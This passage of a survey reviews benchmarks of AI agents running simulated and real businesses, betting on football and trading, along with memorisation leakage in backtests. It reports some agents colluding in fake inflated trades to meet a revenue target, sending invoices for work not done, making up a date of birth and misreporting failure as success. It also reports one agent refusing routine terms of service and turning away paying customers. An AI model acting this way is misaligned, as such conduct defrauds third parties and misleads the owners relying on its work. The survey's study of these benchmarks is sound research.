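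He and colleagues call use of the scratchpad the strongest predictor of success. It can't be the whole explanation, because Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote in its scratchpad more often than GLM-5 but finished with an average of $103,000 and went bankrupt in two of three runs. The agents could also find the dishonest clients without the scratchpad, by using a command that listed every client's past successes and failures. The instructions recommended this command. An agent that inspected a contract right after accepting it could also see that the work had grown. Much of what looks like forgetting may therefore be a failure to look things up.

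Some agents wrote down the right rule and then broke it, another case of the knowledge-action gap. On turn 7 of one run, Sonnet 4.6 wrote down a correct formula for checking whether its staff could meet a deadline, and a rule to take one contract at a time. On turn 8, it accepted four contracts without inspecting any of them. The instruction to run several contracts at once when possible may have contributed to this. That instruction is a weaker explanation for why Grok 4.20, with six days of money left, accepted a contract from a client whose jobs had failed every time.

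In the same test, agents were able to recover from bad decisions. Gemini 3 Flash repeated the same routine every turn and accepted 12 contracts from dishonest clients, all of which failed. It never went bankrupt and finished with an average of $394,000, because its contracts with honest clients earned enough to cover the losses. Opus 4.6 once accepted a contract from a client it had blacklisted and still ended that run with $750,000.

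A longer memory doesn't always help. When He and colleagues gave four of the models 20, 30, 40 or 50 turns of history, three did best with 30 and got worse beyond that. GPT-5.4 did best with 20, because with 30 it issued fewer commands per turn and completed less than half as much work. Each average comes from only three runs, so the best length is uncertain, but all four models declined beyond it.

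Good notes are also hard to recognise by their form. In *FM-Bench* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026), 15 models managed a football club for 20 simulated years. The agent starts a new conversation each time the game stops for decisions, so its notebook is its only record of earlier plans. *FM-Bench* compares each notebook with its version from the season before, on a scale where 1 means identical wording. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.91. It kept adding entries and hardly removed any, so its current plans became hard to find among the old ones. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 0.20 because it rewrote nearly everything, and few of its plans lasted long enough to carry out. Claude Fable 5, which won, scored 0.39, but Claude Haiku 4.5 scored a similar 0.31 and came last.

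### Rivals that respond

FM-Bench is designed mainly to test how well an agent manages a club against competitors. The game covers 20 simulated years and stops 340 to 400 times. At each stop, the agent can use 26 tools to trade players, negotiate contracts, build facilities and choose a team. It never sees a player's true ability, only estimates from scouts who are each biased in a fixed direction. The club's board can dismiss the agent. The score combines trophies, growth in the club's value and the value of the squad.

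Each model played three games against 15 clubs run by scripts, and then all 15 models and one scripted manager competed in a shared league. Comparing the two settings shows what changes when a model's rivals are mostly other models instead of scripts.

| Model | Score against scripts (rank) | Score in the shared league (rank) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 90.9 (1) | 76.3 (1) |
| Kimi K2.6 | 88.5 (2) | 39.7 (9) |
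| GPT-5.6 Terra | 86.7 (3) | 38.4 (10) |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 83.2 (5) | 62.5 (2) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 79.2 (9) | 52.1 (3) |

Across all 15 models, the rank correlation between the two tests is about 0.58, where 1 would mean an identical order. Some of the difference in order is probably luck, because the league ran only once. Against scripts, the four best runs each eventually won title after title without a break, because an early lead brought in money for better players. In the shared league, rivals bid for the same players, ten different models won the title, and the reigning champion kept it only twice in 19 attempts.

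The models did far better on FM-Bench than a script with sensible fixed rules and no access to hidden information, which scored 17, less than half the weakest model's score. But on CEO-Bench, a rule-based program beat every model. The two programs differ in quality as well as in task, so this contrast is weak evidence about which simulation is harder. Six people who had never played before also tried FM-Bench. Their boards permanently dismissed four of them, and the best scored 74.6, level with the model in thirteenth place.

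Even so, the models learned little about prices. A selling club has a hidden minimum price, which rises after each rejected bid. The typical model made 30 offers for every player it signed, and the best, Fable 5, made nine. A script that could see the minimum needed one. The winner did adjust to competition, bidding about once every two seasons against scripts but nearly five times a season in the league.

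Agents that left more cash idle tended to score lower. This is partly because the scoring rule counts cash beyond three years' wages at only 30% of its value. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote in year 10 that it should spend its idle cash on better players, and in year 19 that its reserves counted for less, but it still finished the league with about 2.1 billion credits unspent.

*CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026) puts the agent in a supply chain, where it both depends on other firms and competes with them. Two farms, two coffee roasters and two retailers trade for 90 simulated days. The tested model runs one roaster and Claude Sonnet 5.5 runs the other five firms.

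| Model | Net income | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $15,925 | 52% |
| GPT-6 Astra | $14,369 | 40% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $5,577 | 24% |
| Rule-based roaster | $3,163 | 34% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −$210 | 8% |

Opus 5.5 sold about as much as Sonnet 5.5 but kept less than half the margin. Sonnet 5.5 offered the farms 15% less than they asked, on average, while other models offered 2% to 9% less. The farms refused more of its offers but gradually lowered their prices, and Sonnet 5.5 ended up paying about $4 a kilogram, while the others paid $5 to $7. Its advantage came largely at the farms' expense and might be smaller in a market where the farms had more than two buyers.

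Rival agents can also help each other inflate their revenue. Sugiura and colleagues told the agents running two competing coffee roasters in a 30-day run that they would lose their job unless they reached $20,000 in revenue, and that nothing else counted. When GPT-6 Astra ran both firms, they agreed in all three runs to sell each other coffee at inflated prices. In one run, each sold the other 30 kilograms at $1,000 a kilogram, about 60 times the market price, and recorded $30,000 of revenue. Sonnet 5.5 refused such offers every time. Adding one sentence to the instructions, either a ban on fraud or a warning of an audit, ended the inflated trades. No model attempted anything similar when it had no revenue target.

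### Fifteen real businesses

In *Make Me a Million-Bench*, the real-money test described at the start, agents had to think of something to sell and find customers for it, whereas customers in Vending-Bench 2 come to the machine on their own. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) describes the rules. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses on November 30, 2026. Each business had $1,000, a bank account, a debit card, a way to take payments, web hosting, a browser and email. The agents could not contact strangers to sell to them, and they had to deliver within 24 hours and offer something that a customer couldn't get from a chatbot.

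Andon Labs lists the result of each business.

| Model | Sales | Loss of each business | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $18, $30, $64, $81, $254 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $95, $104, $134, $177, $503 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $130, $265, $273, $303, $311 | $256 |

With five businesses per model, the order of the first two is uncertain. Their averages differ by $113, about 1.3 times the standard error of the difference, and one business, which printed funeral programmes, made half of Fable's losses. The gap between Astra and Gemini is more certain, at about three standard errors.

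The ranking also rewards inaction. An agent that left its $1,000 in the bank would have lost nothing and beaten all 15 businesses. Astra came close by spending only $65 per business on advertising, and Andon Labs credits its win to "calculating that doing nothing was the most profitable strategy". Astra may have been right, just as the bettor without an edge does best by staking pennies. A new business pays for its website and advertising upfront and earns the money back later, if at all, so three days are too short for most investments to pay off.

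But some of Astra's inactivity came from obstacles rather than strategy. It refused to accept websites' terms of service on a business's behalf, sent 21 requests for human help, and took the 24-hour delivery rule so literally that it turned away paying customers. The final balance can't show how much of the low spending came from these obstacles and how much from sound judgement about the odds.

Fable took in $697.91, mostly from funeral programmes and energy reports that builders need for permits. Adding its losses to that revenue gives total spending of about $1,711, or $2.45 for every dollar of revenue. Only 1.7% of the people who clicked on its advertisements bought something, compared with about 4% for a typical business run by people. At 4%, with the same clicks and average sale, its revenue would have been about $1,640, nearly enough to break even before any extra delivery costs. New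 shops without reviews or regular customers probably sell to a smaller share of their visitors than established ones, so the model isn't responsible for the whole difference.

FM-Bench gives a reason to distrust any ranking based on only three days. In one of its simulated worlds, the models' ranking after five years had a rank correlation of only 0.19 with their ranking after 20. The model that ranked first at years 5 and 10 finished twelfth.

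The published losses leave out the cost of running the models, which may be larger than the losses themselves. In a similar experiment, Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven agents each had $300, a computer and instructions to make as much money as possible in 72 hours. They used about $2,800 of computing, spent $360 on purchases and earned nothing. Almost all chose to sleep for most of the time, one for over 40 hours straight. Qwen 3.8 sent strangers $12,431 in invoices for work it hadn't done, and the experimenters cancelled them.

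### Which failures have faded

Early agents often broke down completely in long runs. ZenML's *Long-Running Autonomous Agent Evaluation in Simulated and Real-World Business Environments* describes how one of Andon Labs' agents could not stop the daily charge for its vending machine, decided it was the victim of a cybercrime and sent the FBI several reports in capital letters. Such breakdowns became milder as developers trained models to work with long contexts, though performance still declines over thousands of turns. The top models on Vending-Bench 2 now use their tools at a steady rate throughout the simulated year, and all 15 models in FM-Bench completed their 20-year runs against scripted clubs.

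Newer models also automate some of their tool calls. In a sample run of CoffeeBench, GPT-6 Astra issued more than half of its commands from a program it had written, which accepted offers above a minimum price, paid bills on time and listed the remaining stock. A program like this won't miss a payment late in a long run, but it will repeat any error in its rules until the agent corrects it.

The remaining tool problems mostly occur outside the simulations. On real websites, an agent may have to enter a date of birth or accept a contract. Fable 5.2 refused to give a false date, while Gemini 4 Neon twice made one up and was able to continue. Better tool use won't resolve such cases, because the right action depends on what the owner has authorised the agent to do.

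Record-keeping has improved less clearly. Fable 5.2 still lost track of earlier events in its vending business, and the football notebooks failed both by growing too long and by changing too much. A larger context may help, but the drop in YC-Bench beyond 30 turns suggests that models can work less efficiently when they have more to read.

Bad judgement accounts for many of the remaining failures. Agents in YC-Bench assigned too few people to contracts even though they could look up exactly how much work each contract involved and how fast each employee worked. In CoffeeBench, Opus 5.5 placed valid orders for coffee but paid too much. CoffeeBench also provides a more direct test, because Sugiura and colleagues ran every model again at its lowest reasoning setting. The commands and market rules stayed the same, but six of the eight models earned less. Earnings fell the most for the two leading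 models, which stopped writing programs altogether.

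## A full season of betting: the KellyBench experiment

KellyBench uses a real football season and the odds bookmakers offered on it, whereas most of the business simulations above have invented customers and prices. To do well, an agent has to forecast matches, choose its stakes, learn from noisy results, adapt as teams change, and keep its tools working from August to May.

### The matchday cycle

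The agent starts with £220 and bets on the 2023–24 season of the Premier League, England's top football division. Grady and colleagues, who built the test, supply historical data that go back to 1993 and include results, detailed statistics, line-ups and odds. Four of the agent's tools handle the betting, and another seven let it write and run programs, search files and keep a to-do list. It has no internet access. Each matchday follows the same steps:

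1. The agent looks up the day's matches and the odds on a home win, a draw, an away win, and more or fewer than 2.5 goals.
2. It estimates the probabilities, usually by running a statistical model that it has built from the historical data.
3. It compares its estimates with the odds and chooses its stakes.
4. It places at least one bet. A stake can be any amount up to the whole bankroll.
5. It moves on to the next matchday. The environment settles the bets and supplies the new results and player statistics, which the agent can use to retrain its model.

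The reward for a matchday is ln(Bₜ₊₁/Bₜ), where Bₜ is the bankroll before the bets settle and Bₜ₊₁ is the bankroll afterwards. Over a season, these rewards add up to ln(final bankroll/£220), where £220 is the starting bankroll. Kelly staking maximises this sum on average. Under the matchday formula, doubling the bankroll gives a reward of 0.69, halving it gives −0.69, and losing all of it gives −∞.

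In the season's first match, Burnley, newly promoted from the division below, hosted the champions, Manchester City. In one run, Claude Opus 4.6 placed three bets on the match.

| Outcome | Odds | Probability implied by the odds | Agent's estimate | Stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnley win | 8.0 | 12.5% | 40.1% | £17 |
| Draw | 5.5 | 18.2% | 26.9% | £6 |
| Manchester City win | 1.33 | 75.2% | 33.0% | None |
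| Fewer than 2.5 goals | 2.2 | 45.5% | 49.5% | £5 |

The agent used quarter Kelly, and its arithmetic was right. With a 40.1% chance at odds of 8.0, the full Kelly stake is 31.5% of the bankroll, or £69, and a quarter of that is about £17. But 40% was an unreasonably high estimate of Burnley's chances. Manchester City won 3–0, all three bets lost, and the bankroll fell to £192, for a reward of −0.136.

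A season takes 500 to 1,000 tool calls, so the harness has to condense earlier messages. Grady and colleagues ran five models five times each with the maximum reasoning budget. One run of a model like GPT-5.4 costs about $2,000, so larger samples are expensive.

### Results over five runs

Every model lost money on average. In the table, the log-loss gap is the model's log loss minus the market's, measured on the bets the model placed, so a positive number means the market's odds were more accurate.

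| Model | Average return | Best run | Worst run | Bankrupt runs | Log-loss gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −7.9% | +34.1% | −32.9% | 0 | 0.016 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −11.2% | +21.5% | −44.7% | 0 | 0.016 |
| GLM-5 | −51.6% | −14.3% | −100% | 1 | 0.054 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −66.0% | +33.7% | −100% | 3 | 0.068 |
| Kimi K2.5 | −89.6% | −77.7% | −100% | 2 | 0.080 |

Only three of the 25 runs made a profit, one each from GPT-5.4, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. When Grady and colleagues resampled Opus 4.6's daily results 50,000 times, about a third of the simulated seasons were profitable. A single good season is therefore weak evidence that an agent can beat the bookmaker.

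GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 both did significantly better than Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K2.5 (p ≤ 0.002 in each comparison), although the test overstates the certainty because all the runs bet on the same matches. The order of the top two is much less certain (p = 0.21). The first release had three runs per model, and Developments Today's *A new benchmark puts model reasoning into an unforgiving setting* reports that Opus 4.6 led, with a loss of 11% against GPT-5.4's 13.6%. After two more runs of each model, GPT-5.4 was ahead.

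GPT-5.4's lead depends on one bet. In its best run, it staked 8% of its bankroll at a time and peaked at £496, but lost ten bets in a row in March and April. It then bet £8.64 on Arsenal's match against Aston Villa at odds of 10.0, which returned £86.40, and finished the run with about £295. At 8% per bet, the £8.64 stake implies that the bankroll had shrunk to £108. If that bet had lost, and GPT-5.4 had staked the same share of its bankroll on each later bet with the same results, the run would have ended with about £158. GPT-5.4's average return would then have been about −20%, well behind Opus 4.6.

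The table also leaves out some of the weakest performers. Ars Technica's *AI models are terrible at betting on soccer* (2026) reports that General Reasoning, the London start-up behind KellyBench, tested eight models for the first release in April 2026. Grok 4.20 went bankrupt in one of its three runs and failed to complete the other two. Arcee's Trinity placed no bets in two of its three runs. Grady and colleagues dropped Grok 4.20, Trinity and a small version of Gemini from the five-run comparison.

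### Bad forecasts and the bets they led to

A poor return can come from bad forecasts, bad stakes or bad luck. Log loss helps to isolate the forecasts because it doesn't depend on how much the agent staked. A gap of 0.016 means that a model typically gave about 49% to a result that the odds put at 50%, while a gap of 0.080 means that it gave about 46%. All five models had a positive gap, so better staking alone would not have given them an edge.

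The gaps probably make the forecasts look worse than they were across all matches, because an agent bets where it disagrees with the odds, and those matches include its worst errors. In one run, GPT-5.4 found that its statistical model had a log loss of 0.974, only slightly worse than the 0.971 for the final odds before kick-off. It then cut its stakes to pennies and placed these bets on 60% of the matchdays.

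Even small forecasting errors can be costly, because they make the agent stake more against the bookmaker's 5.3% margin. One agent put Burnley's chance of beating Manchester City at 40% and staked £17 on a Burnley win. It would have staked nothing if it had put the chance at 12%.

Draws and outsiders were a common source of false edges, and Grady and colleagues found systematic errors on them in 22 of the 25 runs. This was partly because the season was unusual. Matches averaged 3.28 goals, against a historical average of 2.67, and high scores make draws less likely. Only 82 of the 380 matches were draws, compared with the usual 97.

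An agent would have struggled to detect this change in time. If draws fell from 25.5% of matches to 21.6%, the first half of the season would have about 41 draws instead of 48. A shortfall that large would occur about one time in eight even if the draw rate had not changed. But an agent could have known before the season began that evenly matched teams draw more often than mismatched ones. In one GLM-5 run, the agent still gave every match a 25% chance of a draw.

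### Between the plan and the bet

Grady and colleagues counted the failures in each run. Most runs had several.

| Failure | Runs affected, out of 25 |
|---|---|
| Systematic errors on draws or outsiders | 22 |
| No general method for newly promoted teams | 22 |
| Betting tools used incorrectly | 13 |
| No principled method of choosing stakes when betting | 9 |
| Season declared over too early | 8 |
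| Kelly code written but never used for a bet | 7 |
| Statistical model never retrained | 7 |
| Answers leaked into a backtest or forecast | 7 |
| Whole bankroll lost | 6 |

Nearly every model discussed Kelly staking in its reasoning, but several then staked differently. GPT-5.4 bet simple percentages of its bankroll, usually between 4% and 8%. This is workable, but a fixed percentage puts as much money on a small apparent edge as on a large one. One Gemini run wrote Kelly code, never executed it and bet a flat £10 each time. A £10 bet is less than 5% of a £220 bankroll but 20% of a £50 one, so each bet took a larger share of the bankroll as the agent lost money. The agent went bankrupt and described the outcome as having "successfully met the system's objective".

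Kimi K2.5 is the clearest case of a correct plan that had no effect. In one run, it wrote a working function for quarter-Kelly stakes, but its betting process never called the function. As its context grew, it could no longer format tool calls properly and sent about 50 broken commands in a row. It noticed that the commands returned nothing, decided to try "proper command execution", and sent the same broken command again. It then staked £251, 98% of its bankroll, on Burnley against Luton through a malformed call, and the run ended in bankruptcy.

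This failure differs from the knowledge-action gap in the bandit experiments, where Gemma 2 calculated the scores correctly and then chose another arm. Kimi never reached a decision about the Burnley match. A more reliable tool interface might have prevented that bet, but Kimi's other runs also lost heavily. In one, it declared the season complete 39 times while its bankroll fell from £220 to £40. In another, it wrote six final summaries and acted for about 18 matchdays as though it had finished.

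GLM-5's tools mostly worked, and it diagnosed its problems well. In its best run, it wrote three critiques of its own performance. It identified the fixed 25% draw rate and an exaggerated home advantage as causes of its losses, and noted that home teams it had given a 40% chance of winning won only about 30% of the time. It never corrected the statistical model behind its bad forecasts. It did become more selective about its bets, which the critiques may have influenced, and this helped it recover from a low of £93 to finish 14.3% down.

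### Promoted teams and retraining

Three clubs move up to the Premier League each year, and their earlier results are a poor guide to how they will do against stronger opponents. Luton had last played in the top division in 1992, so the data contained no Premier League matches for them. Burnley had been away for one season and Sheffield United for two.

One Kimi run used each club's cumulative record since 1993 and calculated an expected profit of 233% from a bet on Sheffield United, who were bottom of the table. Old results outweighed recent ones, as they do for the bandit player who averages a full history. A GLM-5 run identified on the first matchday that its apparent edge on Luton was an error caused by missing data. It added a rule to skip Luton but kept betting on Burnley and Sheffield United, which had a milder form of the same problem.

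Opus 4.6 noticed that its estimates for promoted teams were implausible but used them anyway, reasoning that it should follow its statistical model. The instructions may partly explain this. To stop agents from using remembered results, Grady and colleagues told them to follow a rules-based strategy and threatened to confiscate the bankroll of any agent that bet on intuition. That threat gives an agent some reason to follow a bad model. Opus 4.6 could still have changed its rules for all promoted teams, which the instructions allowed.

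One GPT-5.4 run handled the problem more simply. Its program treated an unfamiliar club as having no identity and relied on the bookmaker's odds, another of its inputs, to estimate the club's strength. Grady and colleagues consider this deferring to the market, not a solution. It is still a sensible default for a bettor, because an estimate close to the odds gives no reason to bet.

The runs also differed in how much they changed during the season. Fully adaptive runs, which kept retraining their models, lost an average of 11.1%. Partly adaptive runs lost 49.6%, and static runs 70.0%. (The paper's text says that most runs never updated their models, but its count of failures gives only seven.)

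These averages don't show that retraining reduced the losses. Adaptive runs came mostly from GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6, which also made better forecasts and chose their stakes more carefully, while Kimi K2.5 hardly adapted. Comparing adaptive with static runs is therefore partly a comparison between models. Losses can also prevent retraining, because an agent that goes bankrupt in November can't retrain in March.

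Comparing runs of the same model removes some of this confusion, but gives mixed evidence on whether adapting helps. The only Gemini run that retrained its statistical model made 33.7%, while the other four lost an average of 91%. But the retrained run also kept its stakes small, and a programming error made it calculate them from a fixed £200 instead of its current bankroll. Opus 4.6's most profitable run never adapted during the season. GPT-5.4's worst run, one of the most adaptive, tracked four betting rules and switched to whichever had the best returns so far, which can easily mean choosing a rule that was only lucky.

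The Opus run that bet on Burnley shows how adaptation can help. After losing £28 on the first day, the agent worked out that its statistical model relied too heavily on how often home teams win. It built a new one that estimated each team's goals and pulled the resulting probabilities towards the bookmaker's odds. The bankroll fell as low as £135 and then recovered to £219. Luck could have produced the same recovery, but moving estimates towards accurate odds removes many false edges, so the change was good whatever the result. Properly measuring the benefit of retraining would require running the same language model many times and randomly choosing which runs may retrain.

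### Papers, a different harness and an expert checklist

Grady and colleagues used Opus 4.6 to test whether the models lacked the right knowledge or the harness limited their performance, with three runs for each change. First, they gave the model a long research report and more than 30 papers on football forecasting and betting. It read the report but not all of the papers. Then they replaced their harness with Claude Code, Anthropic's harness for programming, and kept the papers available.

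The average final bankroll fell in both cases. Three runs are too few to show that either change did harm, but neither gave the model an easy way to make money. The papers mainly made Opus 4.6 more likely to choose the Dixon-Coles model, a well-known 1997 method that later research has improved on. Access to the literature didn't help it pick out the best ideas.

In a third test, the agents received more direct advice. Grady and colleagues had consulted people with experience at leading betting funds and written a checklist of 45 criteria, worth up to 52 points. The criteria include using fractional Kelly staking, estimating how each team's strength changes, treating promoted teams separately, and accounting for the fact that when many strategies are tested, some will look good by chance. On the ordinary test, Opus 4.6 had the highest average score, at 26.5%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro the lowest,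 at 8.8%.

Agents with higher scores went bankrupt less often. About 8% of runs with 11 to 18 points lost everything, compared with about 55% of runs with 5 points or fewer. Some of this relationship comes from the scoring itself, because careful staking earns points and also prevents bankruptcy.

When Opus 4.6 could read the checklist, its score rose to 55.0% and its average return to −0.7%. This suggests that the model could carry out better methods than it used without the checklist, though it still did not follow many of the instructions. The financial gain is less certain, because it was 10.5 percentage points and the model's original five runs spanned 66 points. A cautious bettor without an edge would also expect a return near zero, so the checklist may have helped mainly by preventing bad bets.

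Grady and colleagues use the low scores to answer the objection that accurate odds made the task impossible. They argue that the agents left useful information unused, including almost all of the data on individual players. This shows that the agents could have done better work, but it doesn't establish that they would have made a profit. The data lacked information that affects the odds, such as late injury news and tracking of players' positions. The odds also included a mid-priced bookmaker's margin, while other bookmakers charged as little as 2%.

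### Human bettors and an older model

Two people also attempted the season, each with a week to build a forecasting model. One had two years of experience modelling football, and the other had five years in deep learning but none in betting. Grady and colleagues also ran the Dixon-Coles model, which uses teams' attacking and defensive records to estimate how many goals each will score.

| Bettor | Return | Bets |
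|---|---|---|
| Football modeller | +5.1% | 39 |
| AI researcher | −4.3% | 140 |
| GPT-5.4, average of five runs | −7.9% | 115 |
| Dixon-Coles model | −15.4% | 249 |

The football modeller's approach explains the small number of bets. The modeller designed about 260 features (quantities calculated from the data for use in a forecast) and kept fewer than ten. Several of the rejected features had worked for a few seasons and then failed in a final test. The modeller scored 73.1% on the experts' checklist.

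The agents were far less suspicious of good results. In one GLM-5 run, the agent found a strategy that had returned 2.62% on past matches and used it without checking it on matches it had set aside. In Opus 4.6's best run, an error let the statistical model learn from the results it was supposed to predict, and the backtest showed a return of 9,858%. The agent still made 21.5%, because it kept its stakes small and probably had some luck.

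The human results are no firmer than a single run by an agent. By the modeller's own probabilities, those 39 bets had a 38% chance of losing money overall, and the true chance was higher if the probabilities were optimistic. Three of the 25 agent runs earned more than the modeller did. The Dixon-Coles model lost less than three of the five language models, but GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 lost less than it did. (The paper's closing discussion of these baselines says that it outperformed every model, which contradicts the returns.)

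Specialised football models can have equally fragile profits. *A market-initialised accelerated failure time model for in-play football forecasting* (2026) describes a statistical model that bets during matches at the odds on Betfair, a betting exchange. Over 280 matches, it returned 1.0% with Kelly stakes, but would have lost money without its two most profitable matches. When stakes were set so that every winning bet paid the same amount, it returned 1.4%, and removing its six most profitable matches would have produced a loss. A human return of 5.1% in one season could easily disappear in the next.

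### Remembered results and a test on future matches

All five models' knowledge in KellyBench extended beyond the end of the season, so they may have remembered some results. GPT-5.4 wrote in its reasoning that it knew Manchester City had won 3–0 at Burnley, but then followed its statistical model. Grady and colleagues looked for agents that changed their rules to suit a remembered result and found none. Remembered results would normally raise returns, so this form of look-ahead leakage can't explain the losses, but it could have contributed to the few profitable runs or favoured some models over others.

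*FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (Ding, Guo and Xu, 2026) avoided the problem by collecting forecasts before each match. Four models searched the web about a day before each of the tournament's 104 matches, gave probabilities for the three possible results, and could stake up to $100 of virtual money.

| Model | Bets | Total staked | Return on stakes | Bets against the favourite |
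|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok | 104 | $6,305 | +10.3% | 5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 55 | $1,471 | +8.0% | 36% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 103 | $8,660 | +3.7% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73 | $1,519 | −18.1% | 58% |

None of the models had a better Brier score than the odds. The closest, Opus 4.8, scored 0.4705, against 0.4688 for the odds. These scores add up the errors for all three possible results. Grok and Opus 4.8 did slightly better than the odds on log loss, but the margins were too small to be meaningful over 104 matches. All four models named the same most likely result in 92% of matches, so the differences in return came mainly from which outcomes they backed and how much they staked.

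Opus 4.8 mentioned the odds in every forecast, then placed most of its bets against the favourite and lost 24% on those bets. It also tended to stake more when it was less confident, because it was looking for outsiders whose odds seemed too generous. Agents in KellyBench similarly believed they had an edge on draws and outsiders when they did not.

That approach did poorly in this tournament because favourites won more often than their odds implied. Betting $100 on the favourite in every match would have made a profit of $1,041, a 10% return, without any forecasting. Grok's profit is therefore poor evidence of skill, and Opus 4.8 might have come first in a tournament with more upsets. Ding and colleagues also capped every stake at $100 regardless of earlier losses, so the models never had to protect a shrinking bankroll. In KellyBench, failing to do so ruined half of the ten runs by Gemini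 3.1 Pro and Kimi K2.5.

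## Backtests and remembered prices

The World Cup models had to forecast matches before they were played. Most trading agents are instead tested on past data, in backtests. If the agent uses information from after the simulated date, the backtest has look-ahead leakage. Programming errors can cause this, as in Opus 4.6's best KellyBench run. *Evaluating LIM Trading Agents* (2026) lists subtler cases, such as using the later, corrected version of a company's accounts, or buying at the same closing price that prompted the order. Language models add another source of leakage, because their training data may include what happened in the simulated period.

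### The early reports

FinMem, from 2023, was one of the first language-model traders. It stores news, company reports and its own reflections in layers of memory that fade at different speeds. Before each day's decision, it retrieves the items that score highest for recency, relevance and importance. Its developers reported a Sharpe ratio of 2.68 on Tesla in a test that ran from October 2022 to April 2023, but Li, Kim and colleagues could not reproduce that result. Anyone who repeats the test with GPT-4o is using a model whose training data run to October 2023, six months after the test ended.

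*INVESTORBENCH* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025) extended FinMem's design to more assets and ran it with 13 models. The table shows the returns of two of them. GPT-4o's training cutoff is later than nearly all of the test dates. The older GPT-4's cutoff, September 2021, is after the tests on shares and an exchange-traded fund (a fund that trades like a share) but before the cryptocurrency test.

| Asset | Test period | Buy-and-hold | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
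|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven shares, average | October 2020 to May 2021 | 28.8% | 32.5% | 26.5% |
| Exchange-traded fund | January to September 2020 | 2.1% | 2.8% | 12.3% |
| Bitcoin | April to November 2023 | 21.8% | 22.4% | 14.3% |
| Ether | April to November 2023 | 4.5% | 1.5% | 4.7% |

GPT-4 roughly matched buy-and-hold on Bitcoin and trailed it on ether in the only test with prices it could not have remembered. GPT-4o's training data covered most of the test period, yet it did worse than GPT-4 on Bitcoin, so prices a model may remember don't always improve its trading.

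Li, Cao and colleagues conclude that proprietary models traded shares best, but the averages they present for all seven shares include only Tesla, Apple and the Chinese carmaker NIO. Across all seven, two open models, Qwen2.5-72B (33.1%) and Llama 3.1 70B (32.6%), did as well as GPT-4, while OpenAI's o1-preview (22.9%) trailed buy-and-hold.

### What models remember

Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, asked GPT-4o for past economic figures, giving it only the name of the series and the date. Its average error on the US unemployment rate was 0.03 percentage points for months before its training cutoff and 0.26 points for later months. The average error on GDP growth rose from 0.15 to 0.95 points. GPT-4o reproduced the monthly change in US payrolls almost perfectly for the ten years before the cutoff, but was off by an average of 97% afterwards.

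Telling a model to ignore what it knows doesn't solve the problem. Lopez-Lira and colleagues told GPT-4o to use no information from after 2010 and asked whether GDP growth would exceed 2.5% in each quarter. It was right 97.6% of the time for quarters before 2010 and 98.0% of the time for quarters after. For quarters after its real training cutoff, it was right 40% of the time, probably two out of five. KellyBench's safeguards against remembered results also relied partly on instructions.

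Lopez-Lira and colleagues also prove that we can't measure a model's forecasting skill from its forecasts for a period covered by its training data. A correct forecast may come from analysis or memory. If a forecast is wrong, the model may have made a real error, or it may have memorized the outcome and still imitated what a forecaster of the time would have said.

Leakage can also enter before the agent makes any decision. In InvestorBench, GPT-3.5 labelled each news item as positive, negative or neutral. Lopez-Lira and colleagues warn that a model's knowledge of later events can change such labels. For example, a model that knows about the 2008 crash may label an optimistic housing article from 2007 as negative.

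### Does memory raise returns?

*Profit Mirage* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested FinMem and four similar systems, all using GPT-4o, on NASDAQ-100 shares in mid-2021 and in the second half of 2024. The market rose by almost the same amount in both periods (13.8% and 13.4%), but only the first came before GPT-4o's training cutoff. In the second period, the systems' total returns were 50% to 72% lower, with FinMem's down the most, and Sharpe ratios were 51% to 62% lower.

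The drop fits the memory explanation, but it comes from a single pair of periods, which may have differed in more than the market's overall return. The systems also kept between 28% and 50% of their earlier returns, which is more than the "statistical zero" the paper describes. In another test, from July 2024 to June 2025, FinAgent beat buy-and-hold on Apple, Tesla, BYD and Tencent, while FinMem trailed it on all four. FinAgent could not have remembered those prices, but one year of results on a few well-known assets is weak evidence of skill, and FinAgent trailed buy-and-hold over FINSABER's two decades.

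Li, Zeng and colleagues also changed the agents' inputs to see whether their predictions would change. They altered or removed news, replaced prices with averages or random movements, and changed technical indicators. FinMem kept the same prediction 82% of the time, and the lowest rate among the systems was 69%, for TradingAgents. The paper treats this as evidence of memory, but an agent that always buys would score 100% without remembering anything. Running the same test on dates after the training cutoff would help distinguish memory from a tendency to repeat the same prediction whatever the inputs.

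Fine-tuning gives more direct evidence. When Li, Zeng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on market data that included the test period, its accuracy on that period rose from 52% to 72%, while its accuracy on unseen data fell by about a fifth.

Wang (2026), in *The Only Edge Was Memorized in Training*, tested newer models on 598 earnings announcements by large US companies in 2020, 2022 and 2026. Given only a stock's ticker and the dates, GPT-5.6 Luna correctly predicted whether the stock would beat the market 59.2% of the time for announcements before its training cutoff and 53.3% for those after it. With company names visible, an agent using Gemini 3.5 Flash gained 0.33% per announcement before its cutoff and lost 0.26% per announcement after it.

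Wang attributes the agent's gain to memory, but the market may explain much of the change. Buying before every announcement, which requires no model, earned an average of about 0.38% in 2020 and 2022 and lost 0.33% in 2026. The test of GPT-5.6 Luna is better evidence of memory, because the model received no news or prices that could have helped it.

### Companies chosen with hindsight

Survivorship bias arises when a backtest includes only companies that still exist at the end. An investor who puts equal amounts of money into ten shares loses 8% if eight of them gain 15% and two become worthless, but a backtest that leaves out the two failures shows a gain of 15%. FINSABER's list of shares avoided this bias.

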